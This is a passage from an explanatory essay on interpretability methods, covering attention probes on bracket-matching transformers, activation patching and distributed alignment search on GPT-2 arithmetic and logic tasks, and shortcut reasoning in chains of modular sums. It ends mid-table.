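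The patterns also varied between training runs. The researchers measured the difference between two models as the sum of squared differences between their attention weights on the same string. Over 40 random starting points, the average difference was 2.20 for models with position information and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random attention patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it gave only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24 for one way of encoding this information.

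The models may use the same procedure despite this variation. Many sets of attention scores satisfy the balance condition, so two models could both cancel matched pairs and have very different attention. To tell whether their procedures differ, we would need to examine the vectors that the heads copy.

The experiments also don't show that all these models learned a valid procedure. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, their accuracy was far from perfect, and models that violated the balance condition more were less accurate. Wen and colleagues then penalized models during training for changing a prediction when completed brackets were placed in front of the string. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The models that fail on long strings use a shortcut if the task covers strings of every length, but they may be close to a valid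 procedure if it covers only the short ones.

### Attention that looks meaningful

Attention patterns can also suggest a procedure that the model doesn't use. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy bracket strings, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Copying requires no parsing or attention, because each position already holds the bracket that the model has to output, and the model can pass it straight up through the layers. Yet one layer attended to closing brackets and another avoided one type of bracket, which someone might mistake for signs of parsing.

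Some of these patterns are not misleading. In another four-layer copying model, for example, some attention went to the current position, which fits the task. We can't tell from attention patterns alone which ones matter.

### The dispute about attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention weights explain a model's output before the bracket study. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights correlate poorly with other measures of importance, and that one can often change them without changing the output much. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, which, according to Wen and colleagues, pointed out flaws in some of the earlier experiments and arguments and called for theoretical work on the question.

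Two later papers make a better case for using attention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, agree that averaging the weights over heads is unreliable, so they learn a coefficient for each head instead. They remove random parts of the input, record how the probability of the model's response changes, and choose the coefficients so that the combined attention weights best predict these changes. After training on 2,000 examples, with 32 removals for each, the method can score new examples without removing anything. It does about as well as methods that need many removals for every example, even on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average works badly. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images and also keeps every head separate.

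This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which parts of the input matter, but much weaker evidence of how the model combines them. In the puzzle about whether Erin is white, removing any of the three statements should hurt a model's performance whichever order it combines them in.

The second defence concerns brackets directly. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer, one-head models, but found clear stack-like attention.

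| | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bracket types | 2 | 20 to 40 |
| Maximum depth | 4 | 10 to 18 |
| Length of training strings | Under 28 | 22 to 512 in the basic version |
| Position information | A number that grows with position, or none | A learned vector for each position |
| Typical second-layer attention | Varies between runs, mostly not stack-like | About 98% or more on the matching bracket |

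In the harder versions of the task, Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from each closing position to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a random link lowered it by only 0.014.

The small effect of blocking random links (0.014) is evidence that these models look up the matching bracket. A model that instead adds up the whole string and lets matched pairs cancel would also fail without the open bracket's vector. But it should also do worse when we block one half of a matched pair, because the other half would have nothing to cancel it. The same test on the models of Wen and colleagues could show whether those models cancel pairs.

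The two studies are compatible, since one shows that attention needn't follow the matching structure and the other shows that in some models it does. Sharma and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may arise because cancelling becomes harder with more bracket types and longer strings, which give small residues more chances to accumulate. The position information may also matter, since it lets a head pick out one bracket among several of the same type and depth.

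Even in the later study, the mechanism varied between runs, with one model reaching similar accuracy with the lookup in its first layer instead of its second. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a group of heads that handles nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language, but leaves open whether such models learn the algorithms that researchers build by hand.

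### How a tree probe can create agreement

Researchers train a tree probe on labels from the reference tree, so the probe can output only parts of that tree. If a model consistently uses a different tree, the probe can learn to translate the model's attention into the reference labels.

In the Erin puzzle's rules-first tree, the fact moves from height 0 to height 2 and each rule moves down by one, so we can get the rival labels by renaming the reference ones.

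The nearest-neighbour classifier that Hou and colleagues use takes its labels from similar examples. Renaming the labels throughout the data renames its predictions in the same way, so apart from how it breaks ties, the same predictions are correct and the F1 averaged over the classes doesn't change. On puzzles with this structure, the probe therefore gives any model the same height score for both trees. A model that always combined the rules first could get a perfect score for the tree that starts from the fact.

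A low score is more likely if the model switches between the two orders from puzzle to puzzle, or if a researcher trains the probe on one model and applies it to another. Even then, the score would show inconsistency rather than faulty reasoning.

At depth 1, the probe may agree just by telling facts from rules. The example that Hou and colleagues print suggests that the height label amounts to this distinction, and a count over the whole ProofWriter dataset could confirm it.

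The results for the shortest puzzles fit this suspicion. With only two statements, the probe's F1 on the height task is 100 for both versions of LLaMA and for an untrained model. The normalized score is then (100 − 100) / (100 − 100), which is undefined, but Hou and colleagues list it as 100. A simple cue such as sentence length or order may be enough to separate two statements. On puzzles with four or more statements, the untrained model's F1 is between 44 and 55, so such cues can't explain the trained model's high scores there. Training may still have taught the model to treat facts and rules differently.

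### Control tasks and untrained models

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to find out how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. The control task gives every distinct word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. These labels played no part in the model's training, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them itself. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its score on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

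Hou and colleagues cite this idea for their comparison with an untrained model, but a control task keeps the same model and changes the labels instead. A control task for ProofWriter could give each distinct sentence a random height and then test the probe on new puzzles that contain the same sentences. If the probe did well, that would show it can recognize individual sentences from their attention, so it might simply have memorized their heights.

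An untrained baseline controls for what a probe can get from the input and the architecture, but not for properties that the model learns in training and doesn't use for the task. It also doesn't distinguish the reference tree from another tree with the same statements, as the renaming argument shows.

Bracket depth is a possible example of information that a model learns but doesn't use. Sharma and colleagues could predict depth fairly well from the models' internal vectors, but removing the directions that carried it didn't reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. I would be careful with this result because they read depth from the final layer, and if they also removed it there, the removal came too late to affect attention. When they removed the probe's directions from the vectors that set the attention scores, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 or more.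 So the model may use this kind of information to direct its attention and not need it afterwards.

### How a tree probe can create disagreement

A probe can also miss a tree that the model follows, for instance when the probe averages over heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, and the prompt contains a fact, an irrelevant statement and a rule, in varying order.

| | Fact | Irrelevant statement | Rule |
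| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First head | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second head | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 |

The first head always attends to the fact, and the second always attends to the rule. With the heads kept separate, a probe could easily assign each statement the right height. After averaging, the fact and the rule both have a weight of 0.475, so a probe given only this layer could distinguish them no better than chance. Its results would suggest that the model can select the right statements but not order them. Averaging also makes this model look the same as one in which both heads split their attention evenly between the fact and the rule.

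Hou and colleagues acknowledge that heads can have different functions and that this matters most in shallow, wide models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that learning a separate coefficient for each head helps a lot, which suggests that the problem also affects large language models.

Looking only at attention from the last token can cause a similar error, because the model may have stored an intermediate result at another position. Hou and colleagues checked the other positions in GPT-2 and found a similar pattern. But they did this for k = 2, with the two target numbers always in the same places in the list, so the result is weak evidence about LLaMA on logic puzzles.

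A probe may also treat small weights as unimportant. In the bracket model with uniform attention, every weight on a string of 100 brackets is about 0.01, but the model needs all of them for matched pairs to cancel. A position's contribution depends on both its weight and the vector that the head copies from it.

### Checking a mismatch

If a recovered tree differs from the reference tree, the easiest check is to rerun the probe with each head kept separate and with attention from every position. If the mismatch disappears, it came from the way the researcher simplified the attention weights. The larger set of weights also gives the probe more to memorize, so this check needs a control task.

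Training the probe on a rival tree's labels also helps. If both trees get the same score, the probe can't distinguish between them. We know without running the test that it can't distinguish between the two orders in the Erin puzzle.

The next step is to block the links that the reference tree requires and compare the effect with that of blocking random links. Blocking the links in one layer at a time may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues trained four models to make a verb agree with its subject across distracting phrases. In three of them, blocking the link from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried some of the information through the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the link in both layers. Someone who tested only the second layer could have wrongly concluded that this model didn't need the link.

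Other procedures may need the same links, so we also have to patch an intermediate value for which the candidate trees predict different answers. If the model gives the answer that a rival tree predicts, the mismatch is real. We can then test the model on harder inputs, such as much longer bracket strings, to see whether the rival tree is a valid procedure or a shortcut.

For very small networks, researchers can sometimes avoid choosing candidates in advance. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates whole networks into short programs in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute. One example is a one-layer model for strings with a single bracket type and a maximum depth of 2. Its program has a task accuracy of 1.00 and a match accuracy of 1.00. Because the program includes the steps after attention, it can reveal a procedure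 that the attention weights alone would not show.

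## Adding three numbers in any order

The puzzle about Erin has two correct trees. Sums can have many more, and they are easy to count. If a researcher marks (X + Y) + Z as the reference tree for a sum of three numbers, a model could instead use X + (Y + Z) or (X + Z) + Y and get the same answer on every input.

### Counting trees and schedules

Addition is associative, so the brackets can go anywhere. If the numbers stay in their written order and only the brackets move, the last addition splits the row into a left part and a right part, each with its own trees. Four numbers can split into 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. A group of three has two trees, so four numbers have 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 trees. For five numbers, the same method gives 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14. The counts 2, 5 and 14 are Catalan numbers.

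Addition is also commutative, so any two numbers can go first. If X + Y and Y + X count as the same tree, we can count the trees by introducing one number at a time. A tree for two numbers has a node for each number and one for their sum. A third number can join at any of these three nodes, which gives (X + Z) + Y, X + (Y + Z) or (X + Y) + Z. Each of these trees has five nodes, so a fourth number gives 3 × 5 = 15 trees, and a fifth gives 15 × 7 = 105. For n numbers the count is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3), written (2n − 3)!!.

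| Numbers to add | Trees in the written order | Trees in any order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 105 |
| 8 | 429 | 135,135 |

We can also count the schedules of a single tree, such as a proof with independent subgoals. If the model carries out the tree's n operations one at a time, the number of schedules is n! divided by the product of the subtree sizes, where an operation's subtree size counts the operation itself and all those below it. The formula works because each operation has to come last in its own subtree. In a random order, an operation with subtree size s comes last with probability 1/s, independently of the others.

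For example, a complete binary tree with seven additions sums eight numbers as ((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h)). The top addition has subtree size 7, the two below it have size 3, and the four at the bottom have size 1. The number of schedules is 7! / (7 × 3 × 3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1) = 5,040 / 63 = 80. Adding the same numbers from left to right allows only one schedule, because each addition depends on the one before it. The paired tree has three layers of additions instead of seven, and regrouping also reduces the number of layers in permutation tasks.

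### Comparing classes of trees

A researcher can avoid marking a valid order as a mistake by comparing classes of equivalent trees. One way is to rewrite every tree in a normal form, which is the same for all members of a class. For sums, the researcher can drop the brackets and sort the numbers, so (Z + X) + Y becomes X + Y + Z. Alternatively, the researcher can accept a recovered tree if it matches any member of the class.

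Both methods discard the intermediate results. A randomly chosen tree for three numbers matches a particular reference tree one time in three, but it always matches some member of the class. So a match with the class shows only that the model adds the three numbers, which we already knew from its answers.

A weaker normal form keeps more information by sorting the two inputs of each addition but leaving the brackets alone. X + Y and Y + X become the same, while (X + Y) + Z and X + (Y + Z) stay separate. This seems like a good default because swapping the two inputs of one addition doesn't change any intermediate result.

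Knowing the order can also help predict a model's errors. Suppose a model can store intermediate sums only up to 15. If it adds X and Y first, it fails on 9 + 8 + 1 because it has to store 17. If it adds Y and Z first, it stores only 9 and gets the right answer. The trees are equivalent only if the model can do every step exactly.

### The hypotheses about GPT-2 small

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger tried to find out in which order a model adds three numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to answer prompts of the form "X + Y + Z =", where each number is a whole number from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible prompts. They report that the model solves the task perfectly.

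If the task covers only these numbers, the model can't be using a shortcut, because a shortcut has to give a wrong answer on some input. It could still have memorized the answers, since the training set had 2,560 prompts, and that many random draws would include about 92% of the 1,000 possible prompts.

Pîslar and colleagues wrote each hypothesis as a small program with one intermediate value, P. In one program, the model adds X and Y first, so P is X + Y and the answer is P + Z. Two similar programs start with Y + Z and X + Z. In another, the model adds all three numbers at once, so P is X + Y + Z, which is the answer. In three more, the model hasn't added anything yet, and P is X, Y or Z alone.

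### One intervention by hand

The researchers test each hypothesis with activation patching, or interchange interventions. The base is the input that the model is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the new value of P.

Their example has the base (4, 2, 8), which sums to 14, and the source (3, 9, 7). If the model adds X and Y first, P is 6 in the base and 12 in the source. After the swap, the model should answer 12 + 8 = 20. (The paper's appendix gives 11 and 19 for these values, which is an arithmetic slip.)

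This pair can't separate all the hypotheses. If the model adds Y and Z first, the swap brings in 9 + 7 = 16, and the predicted answer is 4 + 16 = 20 again. Changing the source to (3, 9, 5) solves the problem:

| Hypothesis | P in the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X + Y first | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
| Y + Z first | 14 | 4 + 14 = 18 |
| X + Z first | 8 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
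| All at once | 17 | 17 |

Adding X + Y first and adding Y + Z first give the same predicted answer for about 7% of random input pairs, so researchers need many pairs to distinguish the two procedures.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs on which the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If 700 of 1,000 swaps produce the predicted answer, the IIA is 0.7. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT* that a high IIA supports a hypothesis on the tested pairs but doesn't by itself prove that the network implements it exactly.

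### Distributed alignment search

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows where P is. In practice, a value may be spread over many of the numbers in a model's vectors, and each number may help encode several values.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs, a and b, are both 1. Its two internal values are 0.94a − 0.34b and 0.34a + 0.94b, and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. To test whether the network stores a in its first internal value, we copy that value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The hypothesis predicts "true", but the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". The internal values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back to recover a and b,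 copying only a from the first run raises the total to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation automatically. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. On the three-number task it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the source and record the vectors at one layer. The prompt has six tokens and each vector has 768 numbers, which makes a list *h_s* of 4,608 numbers.
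2. Run the model on the base and record the list *h_b* from the same layer.
3. Use a matrix *R* to read off the values of both lists along *k* directions at right angles to one another.
4. Replace the base's values along those directions with the source's, and leave everything else as it was. The new list is *h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)*.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the answer with the prediction, which is 20 for X + Y first in the example.

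The search starts with an arbitrary *R* and adjusts it by gradient descent to make the patched answers match the predictions, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each hypothesis gets its own *R*, so the researchers compare the best match DAS can find for adding X and Y first with the best match it can find for adding Y and Z first.

The researcher has to choose *k*, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version of DAS that learns it. Pîslar and colleagues tried 64, 128 and 256 and got similar results.

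### Results by layer

Up to layer 4, the researchers could find X, Y and Z separately, so the model doesn't seem to have added anything yet. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum. In the layers between, X + Y fitted better than Y + Z or X + Z, and Z alone also fitted well. This is what we would expect from a model that adds X and Y before adding Z, but neither X + Y nor Z fitted perfectly.

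The hypothesis that the model adds all three numbers at once had a perfect IIA at every layer, but this isn't evidence that the model adds them that way. A swap that copies X, Y and Z separately also makes the model give the source's answer, as the hypothesis predicts, even in layers where the model hasn't added anything. Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this hypothesis the trivial model.

They think X + Y probably fits best because GPT-2 reads from left to right. The position of Y can receive information from X but not from Z, so the model can add X and Y there before it takes Z into account. They didn't test this explanation separately. A direct test would limit the swap to Y's position and the plus sign after it. If the model adds X and Y only at the last position, as the stripped-down models in *All for One* would have to, this swap should fail, and we would need another explanation.

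A successful swap of X + Y also doesn't prove that the model has computed the sum. A set of directions that holds X and Y separately would pass the same test, because copying both numbers changes the answer in the same way as copying their sum. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found an example in a BERT model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS seemed to find directions that stored the relation between the two differing words, such as "dog" and "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation separated the same directions almost perfectly into one part for each word, which showed that the model had stored the words themselves and not their relation.

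The same test had a different result on a small network that has to detect when two pairs of objects both match or both differ. DAS found a value for whether the first pair matches, and a second rotation couldn't extract the first object from that value (IIA was about 0.50, which is chance). This is better evidence of a real intermediate result. Pîslar and colleagues don't report this test for X + Y. Their evidence that the model computes a sum is that X + Y fits better than X or Y alone in the middle layers.

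### Different hypotheses for different inputs

An IIA of 0.7 could mean that the hypothesis is right for most inputs, or that it is a misleading description that happens to predict many answers. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by looking for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. This standard is strict, since a single failed swap disqualifies a set.

Pîslar and colleagues relax the standard and allow several hypotheses at once. A combined model assigns each input to one hypothesis. For example, it could say that the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and adds everything at once when X is larger. The researchers don't choose such a rule in advance. Instead, an algorithm assigns the inputs according to the results of the swaps:

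1. For each hypothesis, test every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with the others, and add them to a group in that order while the group's average score stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the largest group that any hypothesis produces, remove its inputs, and repeat with the inputs that are left.
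4. Assign any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The threshold sets how faithful the combined model must be, measured by IIA. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial hypothesis. If it assigns 400 of the 1,000 inputs to the trivial model, its strength is 0.6. Faithfulness and strength conflict because assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to X + Y first gives full strength but more failed swaps.

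The researchers applied this to layer 7. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.9, combining X or Y with X + Y covered more inputs than any of these hypotheses alone. The same was true of combining Z with either Y + Z or X + Z. Combining all the hypotheses covered the most inputs. At a threshold of 0.8, the differences disappeared.

The two-hypothesis combinations don't show that the model uses different orders. X and X + Y are stages of the same tree, before and after the first addition. If both are needed, the model may still use one order on every input, but have added X and Y by layer 7 on only some of them. Only the full combination includes competing orders, so the important question is how many inputs it assigns to each order, and whether the inputs assigned to the same order have anything in common.

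### Direct evaluation and De Morgan's laws

The second task uses logical expressions such as ¬(¬X ∧ Y), where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Each expression joins two truth values, X and Y, with "and" or "or" (∨). A "not" can appear before X, Y, the whole bracket, or any combination of these, or be left out entirely. This gives 64 possible inputs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to solve the task perfectly.

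One valid procedure evaluates the expression from the inside out. If X and Y are both true, ¬X is false, so ¬X ∧ Y is false and the whole expression is true.

Another procedure uses De Morgan's laws, which let us move the outer "not" inside the bracket if we also change "and" to "or". The expression becomes X ∨ ¬Y, which is again true. This procedure never computes the value of the original bracket.

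At layer 10, no single hypothesis covered more than 50% of the inputs when the researchers required every swap to succeed. A combination of X before and after its own "not" covered 75%. A combination of the optional "not" before X and the value that De Morgan's laws assign to the left side of the expression covered 88%.

The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A patch that has no effect still passes whenever the hypothesis predicts an unchanged answer, which happens often when there are only two possible answers. If the hypothesis is that the model stores X, then X is the same in both inputs in half of all pairs. In half of the remaining pairs, the rest of the expression determines the answer regardless of X. The useless patch therefore has an IIA of about 0.75, which makes a threshold of 0.8 very easy to reach.

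Swaps among the 32 inputs in which X is true all pass, so this patch covers 50% of the 64 inputs at full faithfulness. If we combine this hypothesis with the one about X′, the value of X after its own "not", the 32 inputs in which X′ is true form one group. Of the remaining 32, the 16 in which X is true form another. Together they cover 48 inputs, or 75%. So patches that do nothing could produce both the 50% limit and the 75%. The real patches may well have had an effect, but we can't tell from these numbers. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues guarded against this by counting a set only if at least one swap in it should change the answer. Pîslar and colleagues don't mention such a rule.

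The 88% result is better, since patches without any effect could cover at most 75% for that combination. Still, it isn't good evidence that the model uses De Morgan's laws. The De Morgan value for the left side is X′, or its opposite if the expression has an outer "not", so swapping either value has the same predicted effect whenever the base and source agree on the outer "not". The two hypotheses predict different answers for only a quarter of all pairs. A better test would use only those pairs.

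### A mixture of orders or a flexible fit

Pîslar and colleagues conclude from the mixture that each middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs, and that the network moves gradually from one stage of the computation to the next. In their view, a combined model describes this more faithfully than any single order. They present the two tasks as a proof of concept.

The increase in coverage doesn't establish this by itself, because the algorithm almost guarantees an increase. It starts with the largest group of inputs that any single hypothesis can cover and then adds more, so the combination can't do worse than its best member, even if the differences between inputs are just noise. The algorithm also groups inputs by whether their swaps succeed and then reports that the swaps within each group succeed.

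A model could produce such groups even if it treated every input the same way. Suppose it always adds X and Y first, but the directions that DAS finds carry only 90% of the sum. In the example with the base (4, 2, 8), replacing 6 with 12 then moves the stored sum only to 11.4. The total is 19.4, so a model that answers with the nearest whole number gives 19 instead of 20. If X + Y is 8 in the source, the stored sum moves to 7.8, and the total of 15.8 rounds to 16, as predicted. Swaps would succeed when the two sums are close and fail when they are far apart, so the algorithm would divide the inputs into groups even though the model used a single order throughout.

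Looking at the wrong answers would help here, because IIA counts them all as failures. If the directions carry only part of the sum, failed swaps should give answers that are slightly off, toward the original answer. If the model adds Y and Z first on some inputs, it should give the answers that this order predicts.

DAS is also flexible. With *k* = 256, the matrix *R* has about 1.2 million entries on the addition task and about 2.9 million on the logic task, where the prompt has 15 tokens. For the logic task, the researchers trained *R* on 4,096 pairs of inputs. That is as many ordered pairs as 64 inputs can form, so there may have been few or no new pairs left for a separate test. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance, it raised the IIA in networks whose internal layer was far larger than the input, but not in small networks.

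The problem is worse for more powerful methods. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the rotation with maps that can bend and stretch the space. They reached an IIA of 100% on a language task with randomly initialized models, and proved that such maps can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. Their proof doesn't apply to rotations, which are linear, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some researchers consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

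A deliberately odd hypothesis would be a useful control. One example is that the model stores X − Y and later adds 2Y + Z. This also gives the right sum on every input, but there is no obvious reason for a model to work this way. If DAS and the grouping algorithm covered as many inputs with this hypothesis as with the hypothesis that the model computes X + Y first, the original result would provide little evidence about how the model works.

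Another check is whether the groups can be predicted on new inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), again including Geiger, made this part of their method in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are comparisons between parts of the prompt. An equivalent tree computes (A or C) and (B or C). Using DAS, they found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78.

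The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. The location apparently held only C, which equals the answer whenever "A and B" is false. A location that held only C would have an expected IIA of about 0.81, which fits the score well. Li and colleagues then trained classifiers that could predict the group of an input they hadn't used in forming the groups. They also found a separate location for "A and B" with a nearly perfect IIA, and concluded that the model uses the first tree. Searching for "A or C" and "B or C" in the same way would make the comparison with the second tree more direct.

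In this case, a missing intermediate value made a hypothesis look partly correct for all inputs. The same could be true of the middle layers in the addition task. To find out, researchers could set aside some of the 1,000 sums before training *R*, predict from X, Y and Z alone which order the model uses on each, and test those predictions with swaps.

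## Chains of sums in which subtraction breaks the shortcut

Unlike addition, subtraction is neither commutative nor associative, so a rule that ignores order can be right on some problems and wrong on others. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that language models trained on shuffled equations learn such a rule. Their results show that these models have trouble with subtraction, but the rule explains only some of the errors.

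### Two short chains

Here is a problem of the kind they used, with c as the value to find:

- a = 9 + 4
- b = a − 6
- c = 2 + b

Working step by step gives a = 13, b = 7 and c = 9. A quicker rule is to ignore the letters and add up the numbers, each with the sign written in front of it. This gives 9 + 4 − 6 + 2 = 9, which is also right.

If the second line is changed to b = 20 − a, the steps still give 13, 7 and 9, but the running total is 9 + 4 + 20 + 2 = 35. This is too high by 26, twice the value of a, because the rule adds a where it should subtract it.

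Keeping a running total gives the right answer when every step adds a number to a variable or subtracts a number from one. If the task contains only such chains, this is a valid procedure, and it works with the equations in any order because addition is commutative. The same rule is a shortcut if the task also includes chains that subtract a variable from a number, so classifying it requires stating the range of inputs.

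### Training on equations in order

Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of one to five steps, where each step is one equation. The model had to give the answer as its next token, with no written working. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so results outside the range 0 to 22 wrap around (35 becomes 12, for example).

Each step after the first combines the previous variable with a number. Plus and minus are equally likely, and the variable is equally likely to come first or second, so a quarter of these steps subtract the variable. The researchers generated 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps and filled in each with two sets of letters. They removed test problems that shared more than their first step with the start of a training problem, so the model couldn't rely on memorized intermediate results.

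In the first experiment, the equations always appeared in the order of calculation. The model reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although its training data contained no chains that long.

To see how the model did this, the researchers changed the first number in a problem and patched vectors from the changed run into the original one. The patches had the most effect at the end of each step, and in higher layers for later steps. A model that finishes each step before using its result in the next should produce this pattern.

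Lin and colleagues ran a second test to check what the vectors at those places contain. In the chain a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. Changing the first two lines to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10 leaves d at 15, while changing them to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4 makes it 9. They found that patches taken after the second step matter in the 9 case and have little effect in the 15 case, as expected if the model stores d and then works only from d.

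They also limited how far back each position could attend. Each step takes six tokens, and with a six-token window the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window was long enough to include the result of the previous step.

A model that kept a running total could pass some of these tests, but it would fail on subtracted variables. The tested model's accuracy on seven-step problems varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables, so it was almost certainly working step by step.

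Still, the model may not have learned to read the variable names. Lin and colleagues point out that when the equations are in order, the variable in each one is always the result of the one before, so the model can apply each operation to the latest result. This rule is valid for ordered equations but would be a shortcut if the task included shuffled ones.

### Training on shuffled equations

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on up to five different orders of each template. Its accuracy on two-step problems was still 100%, but with the test equations in order, accuracy fell to 87% for three steps, 57% for four and 43% for five. Reversing or shuffling the test equations made little further difference.

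The number of subtracted variables mattered much more than the order of the equations. On five-step problems with the equations in order, accuracy was 92% with no subtracted variables, 20% with one, and 3 to 5% with more. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model chains the numbers together without computing the intermediate results. This would also explain why the order matters so little.

In the study, the model trained on a fixed order computes the steps, while the running total is the proposed explanation for the model trained on shuffled equations. The survey by Pan and colleagues describes the study differently, as showing a shortcut that works on fixed templates and fails when the order is random.

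A model that used only the running total would solve every chain without a subtracted variable and get the others right only by luck, about one time in 23. Since a quarter of two-step problems subtract a variable, it would score about 76% on them, while the actual model scored 100%. On three-step problems with one subtracted variable, it would score about 4%, compared with the actual model's 83% in forward order. The scores are much closer on five-step problems, where it would get about 35% overall and the actual model got between 37% and 43%, depending on the order.

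So the model can handle a subtracted variable in a short chain, and it may fall back on the running total in longer ones. The wrong answers could help confirm this, because a model using the running total should give one particular wrong answer, 12, on the chain with b = 20 − a.

The models that Lin and colleagues trained as further checks fit the rule less well. These are their accuracies on five-step problems with the equations in forward order, by number of subtracted variables:

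| Model | 0 (%) | 1 (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction of the running total | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 24-layer GPT-2, pretrained on text | 100 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 5 |
| Same, 50,000 templates per length | 100 | 99 | 97 | 89 | 25 |
| Same, 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained on text | 100 | 98 | 79 | 62 | 40 |

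The pretrained GPT-2 handles three subtracted variables but fails on four. A model that reliably worked step by step would also handle four, so the result supports the claim that something is missing. But a model that used the running total would fail on the first subtracted variable.

The low accuracy may be partly due to a lack of training examples. All four later steps subtract a variable in only one of every 256 five-step problems, or about 98 of the 25,000 templates. With 500,000 templates there are about 2,000 such cases, and accuracy on this kind of problem rises from 5% to 47%. Lin and colleagues call the benefit of more data slight and say it doesn't fix the underlying flaw, but the improvement on these rare problems is large.

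Their patching evidence for the running total also comes from the pretrained GPT-2, because the model trained from scratch was too inaccurate to analyse. On three-step problems without a subtracted variable, patches had an effect only at the numbers and the output. When a problem subtracted a variable, patches at that variable's position also had an effect. This suggests that the model adds the numbers directly when that is allowed and computes the variable's value when it has to. If it did both correctly, it would be following a valid procedure for the whole task.

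Another possibility is that the model runs out of layers. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) reports that a three-layer transformer followed chains of three facts perfectly but got only 46.1% of four-step chains right, and predicts that success at four steps depends on the order of the facts. In the arithmetic task, 12 layers were enough for seven steps when the equations were in order, but when they are shuffled, a model has to use some of its layers to find the right equation. However, Lin and colleagues trained a 24-layer model from scratch and found no improvement, which is evidence against this explanation.

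Transformers can learn to track variables in some settings. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one to follow assignments such as "b = a" through chains up to four steps deep, with other chains as distractors. The model first learned a shallow rule that favoured early assignments and later learned to track the chains systematically. Those programs contained no arithmetic, so the difficulty in the shuffled task may come from having to track variables and calculate in the same pass.

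### What a comparison with the reference tree would report

Suppose a model does use the running total and adds the numbers in the order they appear. A researcher compares its intermediate values with those of the reference tree, which are 13, 7 and 9 in both chains above.

| Problem | Values in the model (modulo 23) | Result of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
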